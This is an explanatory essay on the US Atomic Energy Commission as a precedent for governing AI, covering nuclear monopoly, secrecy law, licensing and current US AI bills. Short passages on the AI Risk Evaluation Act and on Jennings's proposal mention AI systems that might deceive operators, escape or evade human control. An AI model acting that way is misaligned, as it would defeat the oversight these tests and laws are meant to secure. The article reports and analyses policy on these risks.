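# The Atomic Energy Commission as a model for governing AI

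## What the Atomic Energy Commission was and why AI debates refer to it

The United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the civilian agency that owned, promoted and regulated American nuclear technology from January 1947 to January 1975. It took over the plants and laboratories of the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. It made the country's nuclear weapons, paid for much of the research behind civilian power reactors and, after a 1954 change in the law, licensed the companies that built them. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish it, after critics had argued for years that one agency should not regulate an industry it was also trying to create.

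Artificial intelligence has brought the agency back into discussion. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, calls the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debate and news coverage. She cites a congressional advisory commission, which in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Vermeer notes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, in The Nation, finds parallels with the AI debate in the magazine's issues from the 1940s, when scientists warned of catastrophe, officials promised prosperity and rival powers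 were unwilling to slow down.

Most of this discussion concerns the bomb or the attempt to control it internationally. The AEC is more relevant to domestic policy, as an example of what happens when a government puts an entire dangerous technology under one civilian agency and then twice changes the scope of that agency's duties.

### The two technologies

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons both depend on fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady and turns its heat into electricity, while a bomb lets it grow uncontrolled in a fraction of a second. Material that can sustain the reaction is called fissile. In practice, this is enriched uranium or plutonium.

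Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. Enrichment is the industrial process that raises this share. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers want around 90 per cent. The same kind of plant can produce both, so the technology is dual use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant can then separate it from the used fuel. Enrichment and plutonium production both require very large installations. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck 1983), the Department of Energy's account, describes an expansion that began in October 1950 and cost three billion dollars over three years. It included enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio and plutonium reactors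 in Washington State and South Carolina.

An AI model of the current kind is a huge set of numbers, its weights, which computers adjust step by step until the model predicts its training data well. A frontier model is one among the most capable at a given time. Training one occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and engineers measure the effort as compute, the quantity of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A bill before Congress, the ATOMIC Act, gives an idea of the scale. According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), it defines advanced AI by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta have probably passed. (The article says operations "per second", but no existing machine comes near that speed, and the figure makes sense only as a total for a training run.)

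Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone who holds this file can run the model on far less hardware than training required, modify it, and copy it at almost no cost. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone may download and which can't be recalled after release. A kilogram of plutonium, by contrast, is only ever in one place. Gibbons quotes two other experts who make the same point, that nuclear weapons offer no real counterpart to the public release of a capability that its users can keep improving.

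### The AEC and its heirs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), often called the AEC's successor, took over only part of its work. In the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, the U.S. Congress gave the NRC the AEC's licensing and related regulatory work and gave everything else to a new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). By Buck's count, 1,970 employees went to the NRC and 6,320 to ERDA. Less than three years later, ERDA and two other agencies merged into the Department of Energy (DOE), according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

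| Body | In operation | What it inherited |
|---|---|---|
| AEC | January 1947 to January 1975 | The Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories, from the Army |
| ERDA | January 1975 to September 1977 | The AEC's weapons, production, laboratory and research work |
| NRC | Since January 1975 | The AEC's licensing and safety regulation |
| DOE | Since October 1977 | All of ERDA's work, with that of other federal energy agencies |

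### Four meanings of governing AI "like atomic energy"

People who want to govern AI as the United States governed nuclear technology may mean any of four arrangements. These existed at different times, and the first two were part of the AEC.

The most literal version of the AEC model is state ownership. Under the 1946 Act, the government owned the reactors, production plants and fissile material, while private corporations ran the sites under contract. Buck explains that the AEC carried this practice over from wartime. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, describes DOE's 17 national laboratories as a continuation of the same model. An article on the website OODA Loop, which is hostile to the idea, reports one researcher's proposal to treat AI this way, with federal infrastructure and private operators. State ownership was easy in 1947 because the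 government already had nearly everything worth owning. The Mint commentary *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* presents the two undertakings as opposites because the US government started the atomic project and oversaw all of it. Private companies built today's frontier models, and a government that wanted to own them would have to buy or take them.

From 1954, companies could own reactors if the AEC licensed them, though for another decade they had to lease their fuel from the government. A licence is prior permission, with conditions attached, to build, operate or release something. An article in The National Interest (2025) credits this mixture of private development and a single federal regulator with American leadership in nuclear technology, and recommends it for AI. A government has less to do when it licenses an activity than when it owns it. But licensing works only if firms cannot carry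 on the activity unnoticed and officials know enough about it to write sensible conditions and refuse applicants who fail to meet them.

A country can license a technology without having an independent safety regulator, although people tend to conflate the two. The AEC licensed reactors for twenty years while also promoting them. The NRC was an attempt to combine licensing with independence. It needs technical competence, as any licensing body does, but also independence from the industry and from the parts of government that want more of the technology. Statute alone may not secure that independence. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* lists 2025 executive orders that put the NRC's rule-making under White House budget officials and required it to shorten its licensing timelines.

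Most people who propose an "IAEA for AI" mean an international agency. The IAEA applies safeguards, which means it keeps accounts of nuclear material and sends inspectors to check that states have not diverted any to weapons. States accept this in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The arrangement therefore needs a bargain that governments want and an object that inspectors can check. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes safeguards as the model that writers on international AI governance cite most, but warns that AI capabilities have no equivalent of what makes safeguards work. An AI agency that did not solve this problem would copy the IAEA's form without its "epistemic foundation", roughly the inspectors' ability to know what a state has.

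These conditions differ enough that evidence against one arrangement may not apply to another. Even if nobody can measure AI capabilities well enough for treaty inspection, a national government might still license data centres. The fact that the US government did not create the AI industry is an argument against copying the government ownership of 1947, but only a weak objection to the licensing system of 1954, which Congress designed for private firms.

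### What researchers have drawn from the nuclear record

Scholars have studied the comparison for about a decade. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web by keyword for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports. She read titles, abstracts and introductions, and kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She added some works from reference lists. She excluded works that engaged too little with any nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing treaties to AI weapons.

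The 43 works fall into four problem areas. One group studies the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed plans for international control after the war, as a guide to how societies first respond to a technology of this kind. Another deals with strategy between rival powers. A third looks for models of international institutions and agreements, especially the IAEA. The last and newest group studies domestic safety regulation of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance. Hatz finds this group rather optimistic that AI regulators can build on proven frameworks, such as the rule that a developer must show in advance that its activity keeps certain risks below a set limit. The group's model agencies are the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration. The AEC, the cautionary example in domestic regulation, does not appear in her account of this group.

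Authors justify the comparison for similar reasons. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, are dual use, could transform societies and affect the balance of power, and might do harm on a global scale. These authors also list differences that are at least as important. AI is software, while nuclear technology is physical. AI advances faster and is much harder for outsiders to monitor. Private industry leads its development, whereas states controlled nuclear work from early on. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Critics whom Hatz cites add that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across most of the economy, while a nuclear weapon is a single narrow class of device.

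She mainly argues that these differences weaken the analogy less than the critics suppose, because authors often use it for something other than copying an institution. It can supply concepts, as when mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would perish, inspired "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage against AI infrastructure deters any one power from a bid for dominance. It can also supply warnings. In 2022, Ord argued from the Soviet penetration of the Manhattan Project that safety work should not wait until just before powerful AI arrives, since secrecy would not keep rivals far enough behind to leave time for it. Finally, the analogy can widen the range of options people will discuss, because serious statesmen once proposed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body, which makes a comparable proposal for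 AI harder to dismiss as naive.

This seems right, but it is only a finding about how authors use the comparison. It does not show that any nuclear institution succeeded for the reasons its admirers give, or that an AI version would succeed too. The selection rules also favored works that draw lessons, since an article that concluded the nuclear record holds none, and so recommended nothing, would have been screened out. A policy can also fail even if the concept behind it is illuminating and the option was worth discussing. Hatz reports a deeper difficulty, raised by two of the works, which is that nobody can rerun nuclear history with a different institution in place.

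### A test for the analogy

For each nuclear institution, it is more useful to ask which condition made it work or fail, and whether AI shares that condition, than to list similarities and differences between nuclear technology and AI. Such a list does not show which of them matter, so it cannot settle whether the institution is a good model for governing AI.

Vermeer's study for the research organisation RAND partly does this by comparing nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering on four characteristics: whether the technology poses security or safety risks, is dual use, presents high barriers to newcomers who want to develop it, and involves physical assets that someone can control. Only nuclear technology has all four. Encryption lacks the last two, and US export controls failed to stop the software from spreading. Vermeer concludes that the nuclear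 model may suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. He thinks the model will be of limited use if AI turns out to have no such assets.

Four cases are too few to show which of the four characteristics mattered, and Vermeer does not claim that his list is complete. The AEC's history permits a closer comparison because the country and the technology stayed the same while the institutions changed. Government ownership came first, then licensing by the agency that promoted the industry, then a separate regulator. This is not a controlled experiment, since reactors multiplied over those years and the public grew more suspicious of them, but one can still ask what problem each change was meant to fix and whether it did.

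If a nuclear policy succeeded because of a condition that AI lacks, the precedent gives a proposal much less support, unless something else can serve the same purpose. If a policy failed because of a condition that AI shares, the precedent is a warning, and probably a stronger one than the general resemblance between the technologies would justify. The ATOMIC Act is a small example. It would have DOE's national laboratories test advanced models for nuclear dangers, such as help with building a weapon, and the AI Now Institute counts DOE among the agencies with an incentive to speed up AI adoption. An aide to one of the bill's sponsors told the Deseret News, whose article KSL carried, that the measure is about research and does not put guardrails on AI. The bill therefore would not yet give DOE the AEC's dual mandate to promote a technology and regulate its safety, but DOE's role would come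 much closer to that if Congress later gave it the power to stop a model's release.

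## The government monopoly created in 1946

The War Department began planning a peacetime law for atomic energy in 1944, and its bill, sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, reached Congress in October 1945. The May-Johnson bill proposed part-time commissioners and a powerful administrator with a deputy, and it expressly allowed military officers to fill the last two posts. Manhattan Project scientists, especially at the Chicago laboratory, thought the bill would leave the Army in charge, and they feared its penalties of up to ten years in prison for breaches of secrecy. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the scientists formed organisations to demand fuller hearings, and the public generally took their side.

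Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival bill in December. He presented the choice as civilian or military control, which was politically effective but a little unfair, since May and Johnson had also provided for a civilian commission. His first draft was permissive about sharing scientific information. Then, in February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had been collecting atomic secrets, and Congress rewrote the section headed "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information". President Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946. In *Controlling the Atom*, a history written for the NRC, Mazuzan and Walker (1984) find it ironic that some of the most conservative members of Congress championed a government monopoly after spending their careers opposing big government.

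### The terms of the Act

The U.S. Congress acknowledged in the opening section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that nobody could yet determine what civilian atomic energy would do to society, and that the law would therefore need revision. The act then gave one agency control of the whole field.

Five full-time commissioners ran the AEC. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent, and after the first two years they served staggered five-year terms. He could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The physicist Robert Bacher was the only scientist among the first five. A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians, also appointed by the president, provided technical advice. Its chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Congress oversaw the AEC through its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

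The armed forces lost control of the programme but kept some influence. The head of the AEC's weapons division had to be a military officer. A Military Liaison Committee, with members from the War and Navy Departments, had a right to know about everything related to weapons. If it objected to something the AEC did, it could appeal to the two departments' secretaries, either of whom could take the dispute to the president. The military later gained custody of the bombs as well. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that from Eisenhower's presidency onwards the military held nearly every weapon in the stockpile, although it could not use them without presidential authority.

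The property rules were stricter. The Act made it a crime for anyone but the AEC to own a plant that could produce fissile material, apart from research facilities too small to yield a bomb's worth in a reasonable time. The AEC owned all fissile material in the country, existing or future. It could distribute some for research, medicine or licensed uses, but never enough to let one applicant build a weapon. Private miners could dig for uranium, but anyone needed a licence to sell or ship mined ore.

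These rules made a private nuclear power station impossible. Section 7 allowed the AEC to license commercial uses of atomic energy once it had reported on them to Congress and waited ninety days. But it could not license an activity that produced fissile material, except in research or in the government's own plants. Any reactor with ordinary uranium in its fuel makes some plutonium, so a company that wanted to sell nuclear electricity could not have obtained a licence, however safe its design.

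Congress also abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or weapons. It revoked the existing ones, with compensation, and gave inventors sixty days to report new discoveries to the AEC. Civilian inventions, such as reactor components, remained patentable, but the AEC could declare such a patent "affected with the public interest". Any AEC licensee could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty, even if the patent's owner objected.

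### Government plants, private operators

By the time the AEC took over, the programme had lost staff and postponed construction for more than a year while Congress argued. This was one reason the commissioners kept the Army's contractors. Mazuzan and Walker explain that the AEC could not have hired the contractors' scientists, engineers and technicians directly without long delays, and that none of the commissioners felt strongly that it should. Union Carbide ran the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. General Electric had just taken over the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, from Du Pont. The University of California ran Los Alamos, and a consortium of eastern universities ran the new Brookhaven laboratory on Long Island.

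The AEC controlled its contractors closely. They could not subcontract without permission, and they had to accept frequent inspections and follow the AEC's safety and security rules. In return, they learned the technology, which companies had no other practical way to do because they could not own the plants or the material. Contracting also allowed the AEC to manage with a small administrative staff and leave most decisions to five field offices.

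The government had a monopoly on ownership, but much of the expertise belonged to employees of companies and universities. The AEC is therefore not a precedent for having civil servants run AI without private operators.

### Results and costs

The monopoly succeeded as a weapons programme. Buck records that the AEC tested new designs in the Pacific in the spring of 1948, exploded the first thermonuclear device in the autumn of 1952 and had fired more than thirty test devices by the end of 1953. It also built up regional research laboratories in Illinois, Tennessee, New York and California. Oak Ridge ran the world's largest programme in radiation genetics and became the country's largest supplier of radioisotopes. These are radioactive forms of elements that hospitals, factories and laboratories use. In December 1951 an experimental reactor in Idaho produced a token amount of electricity.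 But military work took most of the budget for two decades, and David Lilienthal, the first chairman, left in 1950 with his hopes for peaceful uses of atomic energy largely unfulfilled.

The 1946 Act also hurt America's allies. Britain and Canada had given people and technology to the Manhattan Project under agreements that promised cooperation after the war. The Act prohibited any exchange of information on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and its secrecy rules kept weapons data from allies too. The Senate had never seen the wartime agreement with Britain, and McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if it had. Britain built its own bomb, and full cooperation resumed only after Congress changed the law in 1958. Britain might have wanted a bomb anyway, but the cut-off gave it another reason and left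 the United States with less influence over what Britain did.

The Act also required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of every AEC employee and of anyone else who needed access to secret data. Oppenheimer's is the best-known case. In 1949 his committee advised against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, strongly favoured. In 1954, with Strauss as chairman, the AEC refused by four votes to one to restore Oppenheimer's security clearance, after a hearing that covered his left-wing associations and his advice on the bomb. The Department of Energy vacated the decision in 2022 because of flaws in the process. Loyalty investigations were common in the early Cold War, but the monopoly made them more powerful because a scientist who lost his clearance had no competing employer to go to.

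The absence of private reactors is harder to count as a loss. Although senior AEC officials thought industry was better placed to develop power reactors, Mazuzan and Walker attribute the delay to the priority of weapons, a shortage of uranium and the need for secrecy, which would have slowed a private industry too. From 1951 the AEC let some companies study its classified reactor work, and eighteen study teams existed by the end of 1954.

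### Information that was "born secret"

Physicists started to keep atomic secrets before the government asked them to. In February 1939, soon after German chemists had split the uranium nucleus, Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold their results from Nazi Germany. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that this failed at first, largely because it was difficult to communicate with the French group. By 1940, however, American scientists were holding papers back. An author would submit a paper to establish priority, and the journal would delay it and eventually publish it with its original date.

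One of these papers reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which meant that graphite would be an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong, so they turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist suggests that their programme might have gone quite differently if they had read the American paper.

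After the war, Congress had the harder task of writing a rule for the whole subject. McMahon's first draft left basic science free and restricted only the related technology, but nobody could find a workable line between them. The final Act therefore covered both, under a new category called Restricted Data. This comprised "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power, except what the AEC decided was safe to publish.

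Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, and the government can only choose whether to release it. Lawyers and officials call this "born classified" or "born secret". The rule was meant to control new atomic discoveries that might matter so much to national security that they could not wait for an official to review them. It also applies to information that the government never owned. A private citizen may work out Restricted Data for herself, but she may not pass it to anyone without a clearance. Under the 1946 Act, disclosure with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty if a jury recommended it.

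For thirty years the government enforced the rule on private parties mostly by asking them to comply. In 1950 the magazine *Scientific American* deleted several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped researching gas centrifuges, a more compact way to enrich uranium, when the AEC asked them to. Meanwhile, Congress had relaxed the test for releasing data in 1954, replacing the 1946 Act's requirement that publication not "adversely affect" national security with a requirement only that it pose no "undue risk". A year later the AEC began to issue permits that gave companies access to data on civilian uses.

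The only court case came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had drawn it from public sources. The government replied that even public facts could become Restricted Data when a writer combined them, and that some of the article's central concepts had never appeared in print.

Federal judge Warren ruled for the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) and barred publication of the article. He thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and that a delay could matter a great deal with such weapons. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, remarking that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." He also cited a "disparity of risk", reasoning that wrongly stopping the article would seriously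 harm press freedom but that this harm could later be repaired, while a nuclear war could not be reversed.

The order lasted about six months. In June, Warren held a closed hearing on the magazine's request to lift it. Then, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, newspapers published the secret information, the government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November 1979. No higher court had decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. Quist knows of no other lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply.

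The rule is still in force, and in 2001 the energy secretary used it to declare privately developed information about a laser enrichment process Restricted Data. These cases suggest that the rule works when few people hold the information and they are willing to cooperate. When a determined publisher drew on public sources, the rule delayed publication by only half a year.

### Could a government classify AI?

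In December 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told The Free Press that the Biden administration had tried to take control of AI. He said officials had advised him not to back AI start-ups because a few companies with close government ties would dominate the field. When he objected that nobody could restrict mathematics that was already public, he said, they answered that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics underlying AI. This is one side's account of a private meeting, and Andreessen had a position to defend. Fortune (2024) reported that he had written that March that "AI isn't nukes, it's math" and that AI companies should not be nationalised. Fourteen months after the Free Press interview, AWG (2026) asked Andreessen's business partner about the story in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*.

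If officials did say this, they overstated the precedent. The legal definition of Restricted Data covered nearly all information about atomic energy, and private centrifuge research did stop. But the same Act directed the AEC to encourage scientific publication, and Brookhaven grew into a centre for non-military research. Research in the secret fields continued in government laboratories because the government owned the laboratories and paid the scientists. To do the same with AI, the government would have to give security clearances to the staff of private companies or hire them, and either would be a far larger undertaking than a secrecy order.

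A government monopoly could not cover the mathematics either. Much of it is in undergraduate textbooks, and researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Secrecy can still be useful after the basic science is public. The basic facts of fission were widely known in 1939, but the graphite measurement was worth withholding because it settled a practical question that a rival had got wrong. An AI company may have unpublished training methods of similar value. But secrecy was easier for the nuclear scientists of 1940, because they were a small community and war separated them from the people they most wanted to keep uninformed. AI researchers move between competing firms and take what they know with them.

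The First Amendment is another obstacle. The *Progressive* ruling is a weak precedent because it was a preliminary order by one trial judge in a case that the government abandoned. Warren also relied on a specific statute, which has no equivalent for AI, and on a finding of grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. That would be hard to show for a paper on how to train models more efficiently, because most of its uses would be harmless. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less clear whether that reasoning covers a file of model weights, which nobody can read as an argument or an explanation.

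The case for restriction is strongest for model weights. Morland could reconstruct a weapon's principles by reading and asking questions, but nobody can work out a particular model's weights by reasoning. Weights are more like a guarded material than an idea, although they are much easier to copy. A reader of Morland's article would still have needed an industrial complex to build a weapon, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. Warren's disparity of risk also applies, because releasing weights is irreversible and withholding them is not. But anyone who predicts a large enough catastrophe can use Warren's argument to justify censorship, and publishing Morland's article did not bring the annihilation that Warren feared. A law requiring companies to protect the weights of their most dangerous models would at least not restrict scientific papers.

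Some test results may also warrant secrecy, such as a record of exactly how a model helped someone design a pathogen. In its brief in the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish, and it urged the parties to settle such conflicts outside court. A secrecy law already exists for nuclear weapons. Since Restricted Data can come from a private source, the law presumably covers a bomb design that an AI model produces, even if no official has seen it.

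Techdirt describes a White House scheme under which developers can choose to submit new models up to 30 days before release, and officials assess their cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test. But it also prevents smaller companies, safety advocates and independent researchers from judging whether the test is any good, and critics say it favours large firms. The benchmark is the government's own information, so ordinary classification covers it without a born-secret rule.

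### What made the monopoly possible

The Act promised fair compensation to anyone who lost fissile material, production facilities or patents, but this applied to very little property because the government already held nearly everything of value in 1946. The scarcity of uranium also helped the monopoly. The government reserved deposits under public lands and bought ore through an AEC office in New York. Enrichment plants and plutonium reactors were too large and used too much electricity to be hidden. There was no industry with customers, investors or products to defend. Companies that knew the technology had learned it as government contractors, and Quist adds that the war had accustomed many leading scientists to secrecy they would have found unacceptable before it.

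The monopoly loosened as these conditions changed. By 1954 the country had enough uranium for its military needs, according to Buck, and companies were pressing for a share of the work. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, so there was less left to protect. Eisenhower's election also mattered, and one cannot separate its effect from those of the other changes. But the timing suggests that the state did not keep exclusive control of even a technology it had created once material became plentiful and private firms wanted to enter.

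AI resembles the nuclear programme of 1946 mainly in its need for scarce equipment, in this case advanced chips. Otherwise, it starts where atomic energy was heading in 1954, with capable private firms already in the field. Private involvement in AI has gone much further, since these firms own the plants, employ the experts and have customers using the product.

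## Proposals for public ownership of advanced AI

In a 2023 essay for Politico, Charles Jennings proposed that the federal government take over the most advanced AI models and put them under a new agency like the AEC, which he called the Humane AI Commission. Jennings had run an AI company, and Portside's reprint, *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, begins with an incident there in 2014. His laboratory was training a program called NeuralEye to match photographs of the same person. A colleague showed it a picture of his eight-year-old son, whose face was not among the 14,000 in its training data. The program ranked the father's face as the third closest match, and the engineer who wrote the algorithm could not explain how.

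Jennings concludes that transparency laws would achieve little, and that Congress could not revise its safeguards fast enough to keep up with systems nobody understands. But public ownership would not make the models easier to understand, and a government that owned NeuralEye would have been as puzzled as the company was. It could have delayed the program, restricted its use or shut it down, but a licensing law can provide much of that power without public ownership.

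### What the Humane AI Commission would own

Jennings wants to nationalise only "key parts of AI", above all the world's most advanced models, which he calls the "nuclear reactors" of AI. Other companies would keep using AI in their products. He opposes approval rules like those for medicines partly because they would make it harder for small firms to do this.

Private firms would probably still do most of the work on nationalised models. A Boston Review essay, which Tanglao (2024) quotes in *To whom does the world belong*, takes up Jennings's comparison and describes the government as the owner of atomic energy rather than its operator. Companies such as Westinghouse built and ran plants, but the AEC "controlled the core and had all the leverage". Under a similar arrangement for AI, OpenAI or Google would presumably keep training models under contract, while the commission would own the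 weights and decide who could use them.

The AEC's leverage came from fissile material, which companies could not legally own or make. Owning a model's weights would give a commission less leverage, because staff who have trained one model know how to train another and can do so wherever they find enough chips. To match the AEC's leverage, a commission would also have to control the large data centres.

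Jennings proposes what he calls the "Truman option", in which the president announces a national emergency plan within 100 days of the 2025 inauguration and takes control of critical AI resources. He rejects three alternatives. He argues that a pause in development would mainly benefit China, and that leaving AI to the market would be like Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse. He thinks existing agencies could usefully tighten export controls or require companies to report what they are developing, but would be no match for an AI that escaped human control.

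The name is misleading because Truman created the AEC by signing a law that Congress had debated for most of a year, not by decree. When he acted alone in 1952, seizing the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. A president who wanted to seize AI companies would probably need a new law too.

An opinion piece summarised by OODA Loop cites the AEC as a reason not to nationalise AI. It argues that the government put weapons ahead of peaceful electricity, which might otherwise have become almost free. The government did put weapons first, and this is a fair warning that a state owner may neglect civilian uses. The claim about almost free electricity is hard to believe, because private companies have been able to build reactors since 1954 and their electricity has never been close to free.

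### Manhattan Projects and the Department of Energy

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wanted the government to speed up AI development. Its 2024 report, which Gibbons quotes, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The commission proposed multiyear federal contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority rating for their supplies. The proposal shares the Manhattan Project's urgency and public funding but not its public ownership, because the companies would have stayed private. It has little in common with Jennings's plan beyond referring to the same period of history.

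Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, also thinks the Manhattan Project is a poor model for AI as a whole, since private companies hold the intellectual property and make the investments. He makes a narrower case for DOE, based on its decades of practice in protecting secrets, three of the world's fastest supercomputers, and some 95,000 contractor employees under about 14,000 federal officials. DOE's Idaho National Laboratory also helps competing reactor designers at the same time, keeping its teams apart so that one firm's secrets do not reach another. A laboratory that tested models from OpenAI and Google would need to do the same.

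Poneman also mentions a weakness that would matter much more if DOE tried to build frontier models itself. The department has traditionally developed its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while the chip designers Nvidia and AMD have moved to a new generation every year. He wants the laboratories to adopt private technology rather than compete with it. (He also wants DOE to hasten the construction of reactors to power data centres. Until 2023 he ran a uranium enrichment company, so this part of his advice would help his old industry.)

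DOE now has a large AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research but does not build frontier models. President Trump established it by executive order in November 2025. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, the order compares the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the mission brings together 15 federal agencies, industry, universities and DOE's laboratories.

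The first awards look more like a research grant competition than a wartime project. In July 2026 DOE chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, the Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The projects cover fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Federal commitments exceed $5 billion, and partners have promised over $800 million more. Some scientists worry that the programme's practice of dropping projects quickly, as a venture capital fund might, will hurt long-term basic research.

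### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

A Senate bill would also require developers of frontier models to take part in a DOE testing programme. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the ATOMIC Act. DOE would have 90 days to set up the programme, and developers would have to give it their code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a system without complying, including as an open-weight model, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

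The tests would check for signs that a system might escape control, deceive its operators, help an adversary build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. Some tests would be classified. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks. DOE could demand information but could not refuse a licence, and the bill sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly on every test.

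The bill mentions nationalisation in one clause, which would require DOE to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that evade human control. The clause would put public ownership on a list of options for Congress, which would have to pass another law to authorise any seizure.

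The requirement to hand over weights might matter sooner. If DOE asked every developer for them, it would hold copies of all the leading American models without owning any of the companies. That would help in an emergency, but it would also let a single theft capture the most valuable files in the industry. DOE would also be examining some companies it relies on for the Genesis Mission, to which large technology firms have promised computing resources and money.

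As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced. If the bill passed, its testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### Compulsion and shares in 2026

Early in 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use them for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The act, passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to accept government contracts for critical goods. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes a Fortune editor as saying that using the act would have been "a sort of soft nationalization" of Anthropic's production. The department also designated the company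 a supply-chain risk.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used the same law to require developers of powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests. Biden's administration used the law to learn about risks, but the next administration threatened to use it to remove a company's own restrictions. This is awkward for people who expect government control to make AI safer, since it suggests that the result depends on what the government wants to do with the technology.

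In March, the same Slashdot report quoted Altman as saying it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He had thought about the government nationalising AI companies but did not think this very likely on the current trajectory, and he favoured a close partnership instead. An OpenAI executive, asked whether the company's contracts would require it to give the Defense Department any AGI it built, said they would not.

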